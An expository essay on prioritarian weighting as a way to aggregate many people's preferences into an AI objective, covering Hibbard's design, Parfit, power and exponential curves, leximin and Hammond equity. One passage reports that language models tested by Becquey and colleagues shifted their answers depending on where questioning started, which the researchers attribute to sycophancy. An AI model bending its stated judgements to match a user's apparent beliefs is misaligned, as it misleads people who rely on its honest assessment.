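# Prioritarian weighting as a safeguard against majority and malicious preferences in AI objectives

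## The proposal: an AI that gives extra weight to dissatisfied people

Prioritarian weighting combines many people's preferences into one objective for an AI, giving more weight to a benefit for someone badly off than to an equal benefit for someone doing well. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a version of it for AI in 2012. He later described it as a response to the dangers that an AI serving everyone would let a majority trample a minority and would carry out the wishes of people who want to hurt others.

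An AI that serves many people has to find out what each of them wants, and it also needs a rule for when they want different things. Economists state such rules in terms of utility, a number for how good an outcome is from one person's point of view, which here usually runs from 0 to 1. A social welfare function uses everyone's utilities to produce a single ranking of the possible outcomes. The best-known example is the utilitarian sum, which adds the utilities unweighted, so that a gain counts the same whoever gets it. (For a fixed group of people, the average gives the same ranking.) Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, note that social welfare functions appeal to AI developers because maximising a utility is already central to how they train their systems.

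Suppose an AI must choose between two futures for ten people. In the first, everybody has a utility of 0.6. In the second, nine people rise to 0.7 and the tenth falls to 0. The averages are 0.60 and 0.63, so an AI that maximises the average would choose the second future, ruining one person to make nine others slightly better off. It would make the same choice if only seven people gained and the other two stayed at 0.6.

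The arithmetic is the same if the nine gain because they enjoy seeing the tenth held down. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) makes this point part of his case against utilitarianism. If people take pleasure in discriminating against one another, he observes, a utilitarian must weigh that pleasure by its intensity, like any other desire. A utilitarian society may refuse to indulge it, but only because indulging it would lower the total.

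Developers of today's language models seldom write down a social welfare function. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a single truth. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the procedure settles that disagreement by ranking each answer by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule.

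Unlike a sum of utilities, a Borda ranking counts a desperate preference and a mild one equally, as one pick each. It also differs from plain majority rule and tends to push polarising answers down. But Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace a split among annotators with the majority's verdict, which removes the minority's view before training starts. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) list the down-weighting of minority groups among the known faults of RLHF. They also complain that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people's preferences, which Hibbard's proposal at least answers openly.

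### How the design works

Hibbard was writing about hypothetical systems far more capable than humans. He pictured an agent that learns a model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. The utility function is the agent's only motivation, so its designers must build human values into it, but people are bad at stating their values. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men cheerfully explained why they had preferred the photograph they were handed.

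He concluded that a machine should learn human values statistically, much as translation software improved once it learned from large samples of real usage instead of linguists' rules. This approach is circular, because learning values accurately requires a powerful AI, which is safe only if it already has those values.

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes splitting the AI into two agents. The first agent only learns and reports what it has learned. It observes people as they interact with each other, with physical objects, and with a large number of surrogate assistants. Each assistant talks to one person and never to the other assistants, so none of them builds up a picture of society as a whole. From these observations, the first agent infers the most probable model of the world, including a model of every person in it. The second agent then uses the finished model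 to act.

This second agent questions the modelled people to get a number for every future it might bring about. It runs the model forward to a possible future, turns the result into a simulation with sight and sound, lets the modelled person explore it, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so the same modelled person may answer differently on different runs, and the agent takes the mean of the answers weighted by their probabilities. Modelled parents or guardians answer for young children. Living people don't have to vote, which would be impractical given how many futures the agent would need to compare.

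Several details of the design close loopholes. Ratings come from people as they are now, because an AI that relied on their future ratings could raise its score by altering them until anything pleased them. Only people who exist now are raters, so the AI gains nothing by creating new, easily satisfied people. Hibbard also assigns a rating of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead. If the AI left the dead out of the average, it could raise the average by letting dissatisfied people die. He would have the AI relearn everyone's values periodically, since he thought it would be catastrophic for AI systems to keep serving values that humanity had outgrown.

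In its simplest form the AI's objective is then the average rating, equation 7.11 of the book. With $D$ for the set of people and $u_d(h)$ for person $d$'s rating of a future $h$, and with some of the book's notation stripped away, it reads:

$$U(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(h)$$

Averaging treats one person's 0.7 as equal to another's, and Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding people's utilities together. He considers the alternative worse, because an AI that cannot combine people's values can serve only one person, and a powerful AI of that sort would make that person a dictator. He therefore limits each person's contribution to the sum to between 0 and 1, which he likens to the democratic principle of "one person, one vote". In his view, the average settles conflicts of interest fairly and, with enough people, smooths out the inconsistencies in each individual's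 judgement. Someone who gives every future the same rating has no influence on the AI, because only differences between ratings can affect its choices.

This is a large concession. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024), Adler argues that the framework of social welfare functions can accommodate any theory of well-being that lets us compare well-being between people, but fails without such comparisons. Hibbard stipulates that people's ratings on his scale are comparable. A person who dreads boredom and a person who dreads torture may both rate the future they dread at 0, and the AI will treat the two ratings as equal.

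### From the average to the weighted average

Having set up the average, Hibbard turned to Rawls, who had offered his principles of justice as an alternative to it. He considered an AI that would attend only to the lowest rating, and rejected it as politically unrealistic and technically awkward. What he adopted was a compromise, equation 7.15 of the book and in substance equation 12 of the 2012 paper:

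$$U(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(u_d(h)), \qquad f' > 0,\quad f'' < 0$$

The function $f$ converts each rating to another number between 0 and 1. Its first derivative is positive, so a higher rating always adds to the total. Its second derivative is negative, which makes it strictly concave, so each further step up the scale adds less than the one before. The AI therefore scores more by raising a low rating than by raising a high one by the same amount, an effect Hibbard described as "helping those who need it most". Adler similarly defines a prioritarian social welfare function as a sum of well-being numbers, each transformed by a strictly increasing and strictly concave function.

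Hibbard left the choice of $f$ open. One curve that meets his conditions is $f(u) = 2u/(1+u)$. Under it, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.15 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.06. In the ten-person example, the future in which everyone has 0.6 now scores 0.750 and the future with one person at 0 scores 0.741, so the AI chooses the first.

It does so by a slim margin. With eleven gainers instead of nine, the same AI would sacrifice the one person. With a more sharply bent curve, $f(u) = 10u/(1+9u)$, it would do so only once there were 44 gainers. The weighting therefore raises the number of people who must gain before the AI sacrifices someone, and the designer sets that number by choosing the curve.

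Researchers have since used similar concave objectives to train language models. *GTAlign* (2025) scores an assistant's behaviour by the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's own. When both are positive, this ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm is concave. However, the method balances one user against one model and does not address the conflict among many people that concerned Hibbard.

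### What Hibbard claimed for the weighting

Hibbard's claims grew over the years. In the 2012 paper, he offered the weighting only as help for the needy. He argued separately that an AI guided by everyone's ratings would not cause human extinction, because every sane person rates it close to 0, and that by the same reasoning it would not do things that a large majority of people abhor. He added that he could not prove the design free of all unintended behaviour. Even if this argument is sound, it covers only acts that most people hate, so it does not protect a minority from an act that they dread but most people like.

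The book calls that situation the "tyranny of the majority". Hibbard writes that many democracies have constitutions that give minorities some protection, and that his weighted average also protects them, to a degree that depends on the choice of $f$. He compares the function to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare, which many societies already accept. He also acknowledges the limits of trusting people's collective judgement, since the Nazis came to power in a democracy and slavery lasted for most of a century after American democracy was founded. He points out that mature democracies distinguish between minorities, locking up violent people while protecting the liberties of racial, ethnic and religious groups. The formula doesn't make this distinction because it uses only ratings, and a jailed murderer and a persecuted believer may well give the same rating.

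Hibbard made his last and boldest claim for the concave function in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), a short comparison of his 2012 paper with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which had just appeared. The two works have similar ideas, and Hibbard says the 2012 paper won a prize for AI safety work but was then largely forgotten. He presents the concave function as his answer to both the tyranny of the majority and "evil human intentions", and cites Rawls as the justification. He also calls the function "a hack", but excuses it by saying that theory seems to offer no good way of handling human utilities.

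Hibbard had been concerned about people's evil intentions from the start. In April 2012 he was corresponding with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI safety. In their published exchange, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard calls the human tendency to treat people according to their group "the most difficult issue" and observes that some groups wish for the extinction or subjugation of others. He then thought the remedy might be to remove such wishes from the values before the AI used them, through "semantic surgery". The 2012 paper does not include this step. Its function $f$ changes how much a rating counts, regardless of what the rating is about.

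That makes the 2019 claim about evil intentions the harder one to believe. A man who wants his neighbours enslaved may be deeply dissatisfied in a society that forbids it, and the formula would give him extra weight because of his low rating. His neighbours would also get extra weight, because they would rate their own enslavement close to 0. It takes some work to determine which effect is larger and how the answer changes when many people want to enslave a few.

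The claim about minorities also has a gap, because the function responds only to how low a rating is, not to a group's size or identity. Minorities often have low ratings, since outvoted groups tend to do badly. But when a small group is rich and content and the majority is miserable, the weighting favours the majority.

The comparison with taxes and means tests also raises the worry that the weighting gives people a reason to seem unhappier than they are. A tax office can check what people earn, but nobody can check a rating of 0.1. With the first curve above, the same small difference between two futures counts more than two and a half times as much for a person the AI believes to live near 0.1 as for one it believes to live near 0.8. Under the plain average, the two would count equally. Hibbard's AI takes its ratings from a learned model rather than a ballot, so anyone hoping to benefit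 would have to fool the model through years of observed behaviour. Hibbard does not discuss how hard that would be.

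## Prioritarianism and the shape of the weighting function

Hibbard cited Rawls in support of his weighted average, but his formula belongs to a different tradition. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace the summing of concavely transformed well-being to welfare economics in the 1970s. Philosophers took up the idea after Derek Parfit discussed it in a 1991 lecture, and they later named it prioritarianism. Their work bears on how sharply the curve should bend and why it should bend at all, both of which Hibbard left open.

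A prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum

$$\sum_{i} f(w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the well-being of person $i$, meaning how well that person's life goes for them. As in Hibbard's formula, $f$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave. This is the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), which takes well-being over a whole lifetime. Every choice of $f$ gives a different ranking, so prioritarianism is a family of views.

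Parfit's main example came from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined choosing where to live with two children, one healthy and one sick. The sick child could get treatment in the city, while the healthy child would flourish in a suburb. Parfit gave the healthy and sick children welfare levels of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but Parfit (1997) reports that Nagel thought it more urgent to help the sick child, even though the benefit was smaller. Nagel called that an egalitarian decision. Parfit answered that someone could make it without caring about equality, by holding that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are".

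### Equality, money and risk

An egalitarian objects to the gap between the two children, whereas a prioritarian would give the sick child's gain the same weight even if the healthy child had never been born. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived further down.

Prioritarians and egalitarians can still rank outcomes the same way. A prioritarian sum can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so an egalitarian who used that measure would agree with the prioritarian about every case. Fleurbaey (2015), in *EQUALITY VERSUS PRIORITY*, concludes that some egalitarians and prioritarians share preferences for different reasons. An AI would behave the same way whichever of these two formulas it maximised, so the dispute matters to its designers only where it leads them to a different formula.

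People also confuse priority with the diminishing usefulness of money. A hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so even a utilitarian would usually give it to the poor person. But that effect comes from converting money into well-being, before $f$ is applied. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) gives formulas for combining the two effects. If well-being is the logarithm of a person's annual spending, an extra dollar adds ten times as much well-being for someone who spends \$10,000 as for someone who spends \$100,000. If $f$ is also a logarithm, and spending \$1,000 counts as zero well-being, the poorer person's dollar counts twenty times as much in total. People's ratings of a future should already reflect how much money would help them, so Hibbard's $f$ adds a second weight on top of that effect.

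Risk aversion also has the same mathematics. Someone who prefers a sure 0.5 to a coin flip between 0 and 1 is comparing possible futures for one person, whereas priority concerns different people in the same future. One could hold either attitude without the other, but in practice they tend to occur together. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, points out that if a planner applies $f$ to each possible outcome and then averages, the curve of $f$ makes the planner cautious about risk as well as partial to the worse off. He also describes a version that removes this caution by applying the inverse of $f$ to each outcome's average before weighting the outcomes by their probabilities.

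### The power family

The most popular curves form the power family, which economists call the Atkinson family:

$$f(u) = \frac{u^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

with $f(u) = \log u$ when $\gamma = 1$. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the priority. A small gain to someone at utility $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-\gamma}$, so if one person is $K$ times as well off as another, the same small gain counts $K^{\gamma}$ times as much for the worse-off one. A utility of 0.64 is sixteen times 0.04, which gives the ratios in the table's third column.

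| $\gamma$ | $f(u)$ | Weight of a small gain at 0.04 against one at 0.64 | Equal level that is as good as half the people at 0.04 and half at 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | $u$ | 1 to 1 | 0.34 |
| 1/2 | $2\sqrt{u}$ | 4 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $\log u$ | 16 to 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | $-1/u$ | 256 to 1 | 0.075 |

The last column may be easier to judge. With the curve $-1/u$, an AI would choose 0.08 for everybody over 0.04 for half the population and 0.64 for the other half. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

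In Nagel's example of the children, the verdict depends on the choice of weighting function. On Parfit's numbers, the square root and the logarithm both favour the suburb. Only $-1/u$ favours the city, and narrowly (a total of −0.150 against −0.151). So a prioritarian whose curve many would call steep could still reject the decision that Parfit used to introduce the view.

Hibbard's conditions rule out half of this family. He wanted $f$ to return numbers between 0 and 1, but both the logarithm and $-1/u$ fall to minus infinity as utility approaches 0. His design assigns the dead a utility of 0, and some people alive today will die whatever the AI does. With either function, every future would score minus infinity, so the AI could not choose between them.

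The square root meets his conditions. Its slope is infinite at 0, so a small enough gain for a person at 0 outweighs an equal gain for each of any number of people higher up. Adler and Treich therefore call zero a point of absolute priority, which it is under every power curve. But the loss from pushing someone down to 0 is finite under the square root. In the ten-person example, an AI with a square-root curve would sacrifice the one person once thirteen others gained.

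### Where zero lies

Power curves depend on ratios between people's utilities, and those ratios are meaningless until someone fixes the zero point of the utility scale. Similarly, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

*Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel, 2021) shows how an option nobody would choose can change a prioritarian planner's decision. Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives. A planner can give each of them 1 unit of well-being, or give Bob 3 units and Ann nothing. Suppose the planner sets zero at the lowest level of well-being in any available option and adds the square roots of Ann's and Bob's levels. The first option is then (1, 1), for a total of 2, and the second is (0, 3), for a total of about 1.73, so the planner helps both. Adding a third option that makes both lives worse by 100 units lowers the zero,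 and the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The second now has the higher total, by 20.15 to 20.10, so the planner helps only Bob. Nebel observes that anyone could manipulate such a planner by adding or removing options that appeal to nobody.

A fixed zero avoids that trick, but power curves don't work below it. The square root and the logarithm are undefined there. With $\gamma = 3$, the formula returns numbers for negative well-being, but they rise as people get worse off, so the planner would try to make miserable people more miserable. Adler and Treich therefore suggest putting zero at or below the lowest level of well-being in any available outcome. Nebel doubts that any lower bound exists, since for any terrible life one can imagine a worse one with more suffering.

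Hibbard's scale gives death the lowest possible score, 0. A person who would rather die than be tortured cannot express this preference, because torture cannot score below death. If the designers extended the scale downwards to include fates worse than death, they would have to renumber everything above them. With a power curve, the renumbering alone could change the AI's choices between futures that contain no such fates.

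The exponential family, also known as the Kolm-Pollak family, does not have this weakness:

$$f(u) = -e^{-\lambda u}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Adding a constant $b$ to everyone's utility multiplies every term in the sum by the same positive number, $e^{-\lambda b}$, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The relative weight of two people's gains depends on the difference between their utilities rather than their ratio. With $\lambda$ at about 4.62, the weight halves with every 0.15 that a person's utility rises. A small gain at 0.04 then outweighs an equal gain at 0.64 by 16 to 1, as it does with the logarithm. The ratio is also 16 to 1 between 0.34 and 0.94, where the logarithm gives less than 3 to 1. A designer choosing between the two families is therefore also deciding whether someone at 0.34 is badly off enough to get strong priority.

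The exponential has a finite slope at the bottom and is defined for negative numbers, and a designer can scale and shift it to run from 0 to 1, as Hibbard required. In the ten-person example, an AI with this curve would accept the sacrifice only if at least 41 people gained.

An exponential weighting function needs a fixed unit of well-being. If the raters switched to a scale from 0 to 100, the designer would have to divide $\lambda$ by 100 to keep the AI's choices the same, whereas a power curve would need no adjustment. The legal scholar Matthew Adler rejects the exponential for this reason, because he thinks well-being has no natural unit. Nebel replies that many constants in physics have units. A tree that doubles in height every year follows an exponential law, but that doesn't make the year a natural unit of time. Nebel's reply seems right, and the objection has little force anyway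 for an AI with a stipulated scale, since the designers have already chosen the unit.

### Arguments for priority, and against it

Parfit's best-known argument, the levelling-down objection, is directed at egalitarians. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is good in at least one respect, however it happens. A disaster that reduced the better off to everyone else's level would remove inequality without helping anyone. Egalitarians must therefore accept that the disaster is good in one respect, even if it is bad on balance, and many people find that absurd. Prioritarians avoid the problem because they hold that a loss for some people with no gain for anyone is bad in every respect.

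The philosopher Larry Temkin replies that the objection depends on the unstated premise that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. He thinks this premise is false. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will be happy. Having the first child seems worse, though it is worse for nobody, since that child would otherwise never exist. Prioritarians can give up the premise and still press the objection with particular cases. If four people could have well-being levels of 3, 7, 10 and 15, it is hard to see how levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5 would be better in any respect.

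Even if the levelling-down objection succeeds, it gives no reason to weight anyone's well-being, because utilitarians avoid levelling down too. The positive case for weighting rests on the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the transfer narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. Going from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) is such a transfer. A utilitarian is indifferent to it because the sum stays at 1.

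Adler defends the Pigou-Dalton principle by treating each person as having a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. In a pure transfer, both people have the same amount at stake, so if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim, the worse-off person must have the stronger one. A utilitarian would deny that it does. Some people find it more natural that the larger gain should always take priority, whoever gets it, and that principle leads to the utilitarian sum. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Adler and Treich quote, could not see why "such an ad hoc ethical principle should be awarded a name". Neither side has an argument that should do much to persuade the other, so the case for Pigou-Dalton depends on how strongly one feels about examples like Nagel's.

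Separability, the other important principle, is the one that divides prioritarians from many egalitarians. It requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Suppose a policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick, on a distant planet, stays where he is. One egalitarian rule multiplies the lowest level by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the total from 390 to 392, so it counts as an improvement. If he is at 10, the policy lowers the total from 230 to 228, so it counts as a change for the worse. Parfit similarly objected that if we judged whether to have children by their effect on average well-being, the answer would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

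Temkin accepts the dependence. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and argues that they should sacrifice more to do so if its people are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off. A prioritarian can reply that the benefit is worth the same in both cases, but that in the second we also have reason to regret that the travellers cannot send the asteroid to a poorer planet.

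The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds three conditions to these two principles: a gain for some with no loss for others is an improvement, it doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being, and sufficiently small changes in well-being do not reverse a ranking. Only prioritarian rankings satisfy all five. This theorem does not determine a particular $f$, so the choice of curve needs a separate argument.

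### Has the measure already done the work?

Prioritarian weighting requires us to say when two gains in well-being are equal. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarians can do this. For any weighting function $f$ they choose, one can define a new measure of well-being, $w^* = f(w)$. The prioritarian sum of $f(w)$ is then a utilitarian sum of $w^*$, and the two views look like one view in different notation.

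The usual reply is that $w$ and $w^*$ assign different sizes to people's gains. The views do differ if something other than the moral ranking determines which measure is right, but it is unclear what that would be.

Economists often use people's preferences between gambles to place outcomes on a scale. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome and a coin flip between a better and a worse one, economists place the sure outcome exactly halfway between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this method yields a consistent scale for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use the word "utility" both for this scale and for a person's good, and switch between the two meanings. As a result, they assume that risk to a person's well-being is never bad for that person, which he finds implausible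 on its face, though he allows that it has a theoretical defence. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noted in 1951 that the square of the scale could describe the same gambles, so the theorem gives the original scale no special ethical standing.

In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) distinguishes two theories that share the name. "Primitivist" prioritarians weight quantities of well-being, treated as a basic notion, while "technical" prioritarians weight von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves argues that the intuition about helping the worse off gives no support to the technical version. This is plausible because a utility scale built from gambles already reflects people's attitudes to risk, and we can't work out from sympathy for the badly off how much more concave to make it.

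Hibbard's ratings have neither foundation, and nothing in his procedure establishes what a step of 0.1 means. Suppose people are sparing with high ratings, so that each person's rating is the square of their well-being. Someone with well-being of 0.2 gives a rating of 0.04, and someone with 0.8 gives 0.64. An AI that applies the square root turns those ratings back into 0.2 and 0.8. Its designers would believe they had given the worse-off person four times the priority of the better-off one, but the AI would be adding up well-being with no priority for anyone. If people were generous with high ratings, the same curve would give more priority than the designers intended.

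### Well-being and ratings of whole futures

Even a perfectly calibrated rating would not measure what prioritarians apply $f$ to, which is how well a person's own life goes. Adler and Treich take the economist's view that a person is better off with what they prefer, but they count only preferences about things like the person's own consumption, health, leisure and surroundings. Hibbard's raters judge an entire future, including what happens to other people.

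A wealthy, healthy woman might be so appalled by poverty that she rates the present course of the world at 0.1, while a poor man who expects little from life rates it at 0.5. Parfit's reason for priority favours the man, because his life is going badly, but the formula gives the extra weight to the woman. She would probably use her influence to help him, but someone who rated it at 0.1 because they thought the wrong people were prospering would get the same extra weight.

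The argument from separability also becomes much less useful. Separability lets a planner ignore everyone whose well-being stays the same, which is convenient when a policy touches only a few people. But when ratings cover the whole future, anyone who cares about the outcome counts as affected, however far away they live. The formula is still separable in the ratings, but the ratings depend on how other people fare.

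A designer could try to close this gap by asking people to rate only their own lives in each future. That would bring the AI closer to prioritarianism as philosophers understand it, but it would also discard part of what Hibbard wanted the AI to learn, since many human values concern other people.

### Choosing the curve by asking

Adler and Treich say that thought experiments can help determine $\gamma$, and point to surveys of people's aversion to inequality. One possible question, based on the last column of the table above, is what equal level for everyone would be as good as having half the people at 0.04 and half at 0.64. If someone answers 0.25, their answer matches the square root. If the same person's answer about another pair of levels implies a different $\gamma$, then no power curve describes their view.

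Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, have automated this sort of questioning. They assume that the respondent ranks outcomes by how badly each group fares, using a power mean:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_{g} a_g\, s_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

Here $s_g$ is the disutility of group $g$, $a_g$ is the group's known weight, and a lower total is better. At $p = 1$ this is a weighted average, so the ranking is utilitarian. As $p$ grows, the worst-hit group counts for more, and in the limit only that group counts. If disutility is 1 minus utility, any finite $p$ above 1 gives a prioritarian ranking with $f(u) = 1 - (1-u)^p$, which runs from 0 to 1 as Hibbard wanted. Setting $p$ to about 3.8 gives the 16-to-1 priority between utilities of 0.04 and 0.64.

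The method finds $p$ roughly as one guesses a number by repeatedly halving the range. It presents two outcomes whose ranking depends on whether $p$ is high or low, asks which is better, discards the values of $p$ that conflict with the answer, and repeats. Changing $p$ from 1 to 2 matters far more than changing it from 50 to 51, so the search measures its progress by how much the evaluation of an outcome can differ between two values of $p$. The number of questions grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

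Becquey and colleagues tried it on four language models: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The search needed ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. But the result depended on where the search began. In a scenario about disaster relief, all four models came out as approximately utilitarian when the search started at $p = 1$, and they tended to be more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's apparent beliefs, and suggest mixing in random dilemmas to disrupt it. Llama 4 was also more egalitarian about disaster relief than Llama 3.3 or Gemma 3.

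The search assumes that the respondent has a fixed $p$ and will converge on a number even if the respondent has none, so its speed is poor evidence that it found a real value. A designer could not safely take $f$ from these models' answers. The experiments did not test whether people would answer more consistently.

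## Maximin and leximin: absolute priority for the worst off

A steeper weighting function gives the worst off more priority, and in the limit their priority becomes absolute, as it is under maximin and leximin. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the lowest utility in each. Leximin also starts with the lowest utilities, but if those tie, it compares the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on until two differ.

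Suppose three people have utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in one future and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 in another. Maximin ranks the futures equally, because the lowest utility is 0.2 in both. Leximin ranks the second future higher, because its second-lowest utility is 0.7 rather than 0.5. Maximin can rank two futures equally even when some people are better off in one and nobody is worse off. For example, it ranks (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) no higher than (0.2, 0.3, 0.3), so an AI that followed it would have no reason to choose the first.

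Maximin is the rule that Hibbard rejected before he settled on the weighted average. Equation 7.14 of his book replaces the average rating with the minimum:

$$U(h) = \min_{d \in D} u_d(h)$$

Leximin, which he did not discuss alongside it, escapes some of his objections.

### The steep end of the power family

When $\gamma$ is above 1, an AI that maximises the power-family sum minimises the sum of $u^{-(\gamma-1)}$ over everyone. The worst-off person contributes the largest term, and raising $\gamma$ increases that term's share of the sum until it dominates.

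Leximin ranks an outcome in which ten people all have utility 0.11 above one in which one person has 0.10 and the other nine have 0.90. The power-family sum gives the same ranking only if $1.1^{\gamma-1}$ is greater than 10, which requires a $\gamma$ of about 25. With eight billion people instead of ten, $\gamma$ must be about 240. If the lowest utilities in two outcomes are equal, their terms cancel and the next-lowest utilities determine the ranking, so the sum approaches leximin rather than maximin as $\gamma$ increases. But no finite $\gamma$ matches leximin for every pair of outcomes, because the required value rises as the gap between the lowest utilities shrinks.

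If the AI rounded its ratings to hundredths, the exponential curve $-e^{-\lambda u}$ would reproduce leximin exactly for eight billion people once $\lambda$ reached about 2,300. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that curve meets all of Hibbard's conditions, so leximin on a rounded scale is an extreme case of his formula.

### Comparing levels without measuring gains

To apply leximin, a planner only needs to know who is worse off than whom. Squaring everyone's rating, or changing all the ratings in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change leximin's ranking. The previous section's worries about the zero point, the unit and people who rarely give high ratings therefore don't arise.

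The utilitarian sum instead requires comparisons of people's gains but not of their levels, so adding a separate constant to each person's utility doesn't change how it ranks options. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) derives the two rules from lists of conditions that differ only in which of these comparisons the planner may use.

Needing less information helps an AI that learns from rough ratings less than it might seem, because leximin still depends heavily on comparing levels correctly, and Hibbard only assumes that people's ratings are comparable. His AI also averages each modelled person's answers, and an average depends on the spacing of the scale as well as its order. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once a planner could compare people's welfare at all, needing less information would not really make it easier to gather.

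### Hammond's equity condition

The economist Peter Hammond proposed the best-known argument for leximin in 1976. Suppose two people disagree about two outcomes, nobody else is affected, and one of the two is worse off than the other in both. Hammond equity requires the planner to side with the worse-off person, however much the other stands to lose. If $i$ is the worse-off person and $j$ the better-off one, outcome $x$ is better than outcome $y$ whenever

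$$y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j$$

Raising one person from 0.10 to 0.11 is therefore an improvement even if it lowers another from 0.90 to 0.12. The Pigou-Dalton principle is much weaker, because it applies only when the worse-off person gains as much as the better-off one loses.

Hammond equity is stated only for conflicts between two people, but it also settles conflicts between one person and everyone else. By Hammond equity, (0.12, 0.25, 0.9) is better than (0.1, 0.9, 0.9), since the first person gains and only the second loses. For the same reason, (0.14, 0.25, 0.25) is better still, and (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) is better than that for everyone. So (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) is better than (0.1, 0.9, 0.9). With a million well-off people, the chain would need a million steps, but the first person's gain at each step can be as small as necessary. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that other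 notions of equity extend in the same way from two-person conflicts to all choices.

d'Aspremont and Gevers, who credit Hammond with the argument, prove that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity and three further conditions. Anonymity rules out giving anyone extra weight because of who they are. Strong Pareto, which counts a gain for some with no loss for others as an improvement, rules out maximin. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on people's utilities in those two. It excludes planners like Nebel's, who changed course when someone added an option that appealed to nobody. Hammond equity itself eliminates the utilitarian sum and every concave weighting with a fixed curve, since each of them lets a large loss to one person outweigh a small enough gain to another.

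This theorem does not need separability, but a second proof does. In it, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive Hammond equity instead of assuming it. They let the planner compare only levels, so in a two-person conflict of Hammond's kind the planner knows the order of the four levels but not the size of anyone's gain. Separability stops the planner from consulting other people's levels. All such conflicts therefore look alike, and the planner must either always side with the worse-off person or always side with the better-off one. Always siding with the better-off person leads to leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best off. A last condition, minimal equity, excludes leximax and leaves leximin.

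The second proof should not persuade someone who thinks that the size of a gain matters, because it assumes that the planner doesn't know the sizes of gains. The first is harder to reject for anyone who finds Hammond equity attractive in two-person cases, because they would have to accept its consequences for millions of people or give up one of the other conditions, which are hard to fault.

### Two kinds of tyranny

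*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that makes absolute priority look more reasonable. Equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

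Suppose the rescue raises Jones from 0.04 to 0.64 and lowers each viewer from 0.8 to 0.799. An AI that maximises the utilitarian sum would leave him there if more than 600 people were watching. The threshold rises to about 1,070 viewers with a square-root curve and about 15,000 with the curve $-1/u$. Every concave weighting has such a threshold. An AI following leximin would rescue Jones however many people were watching, provided he is the worst off, but it would also lower every viewer from 0.8 to 0.1 to raise Jones from 0.040 to 0.041.

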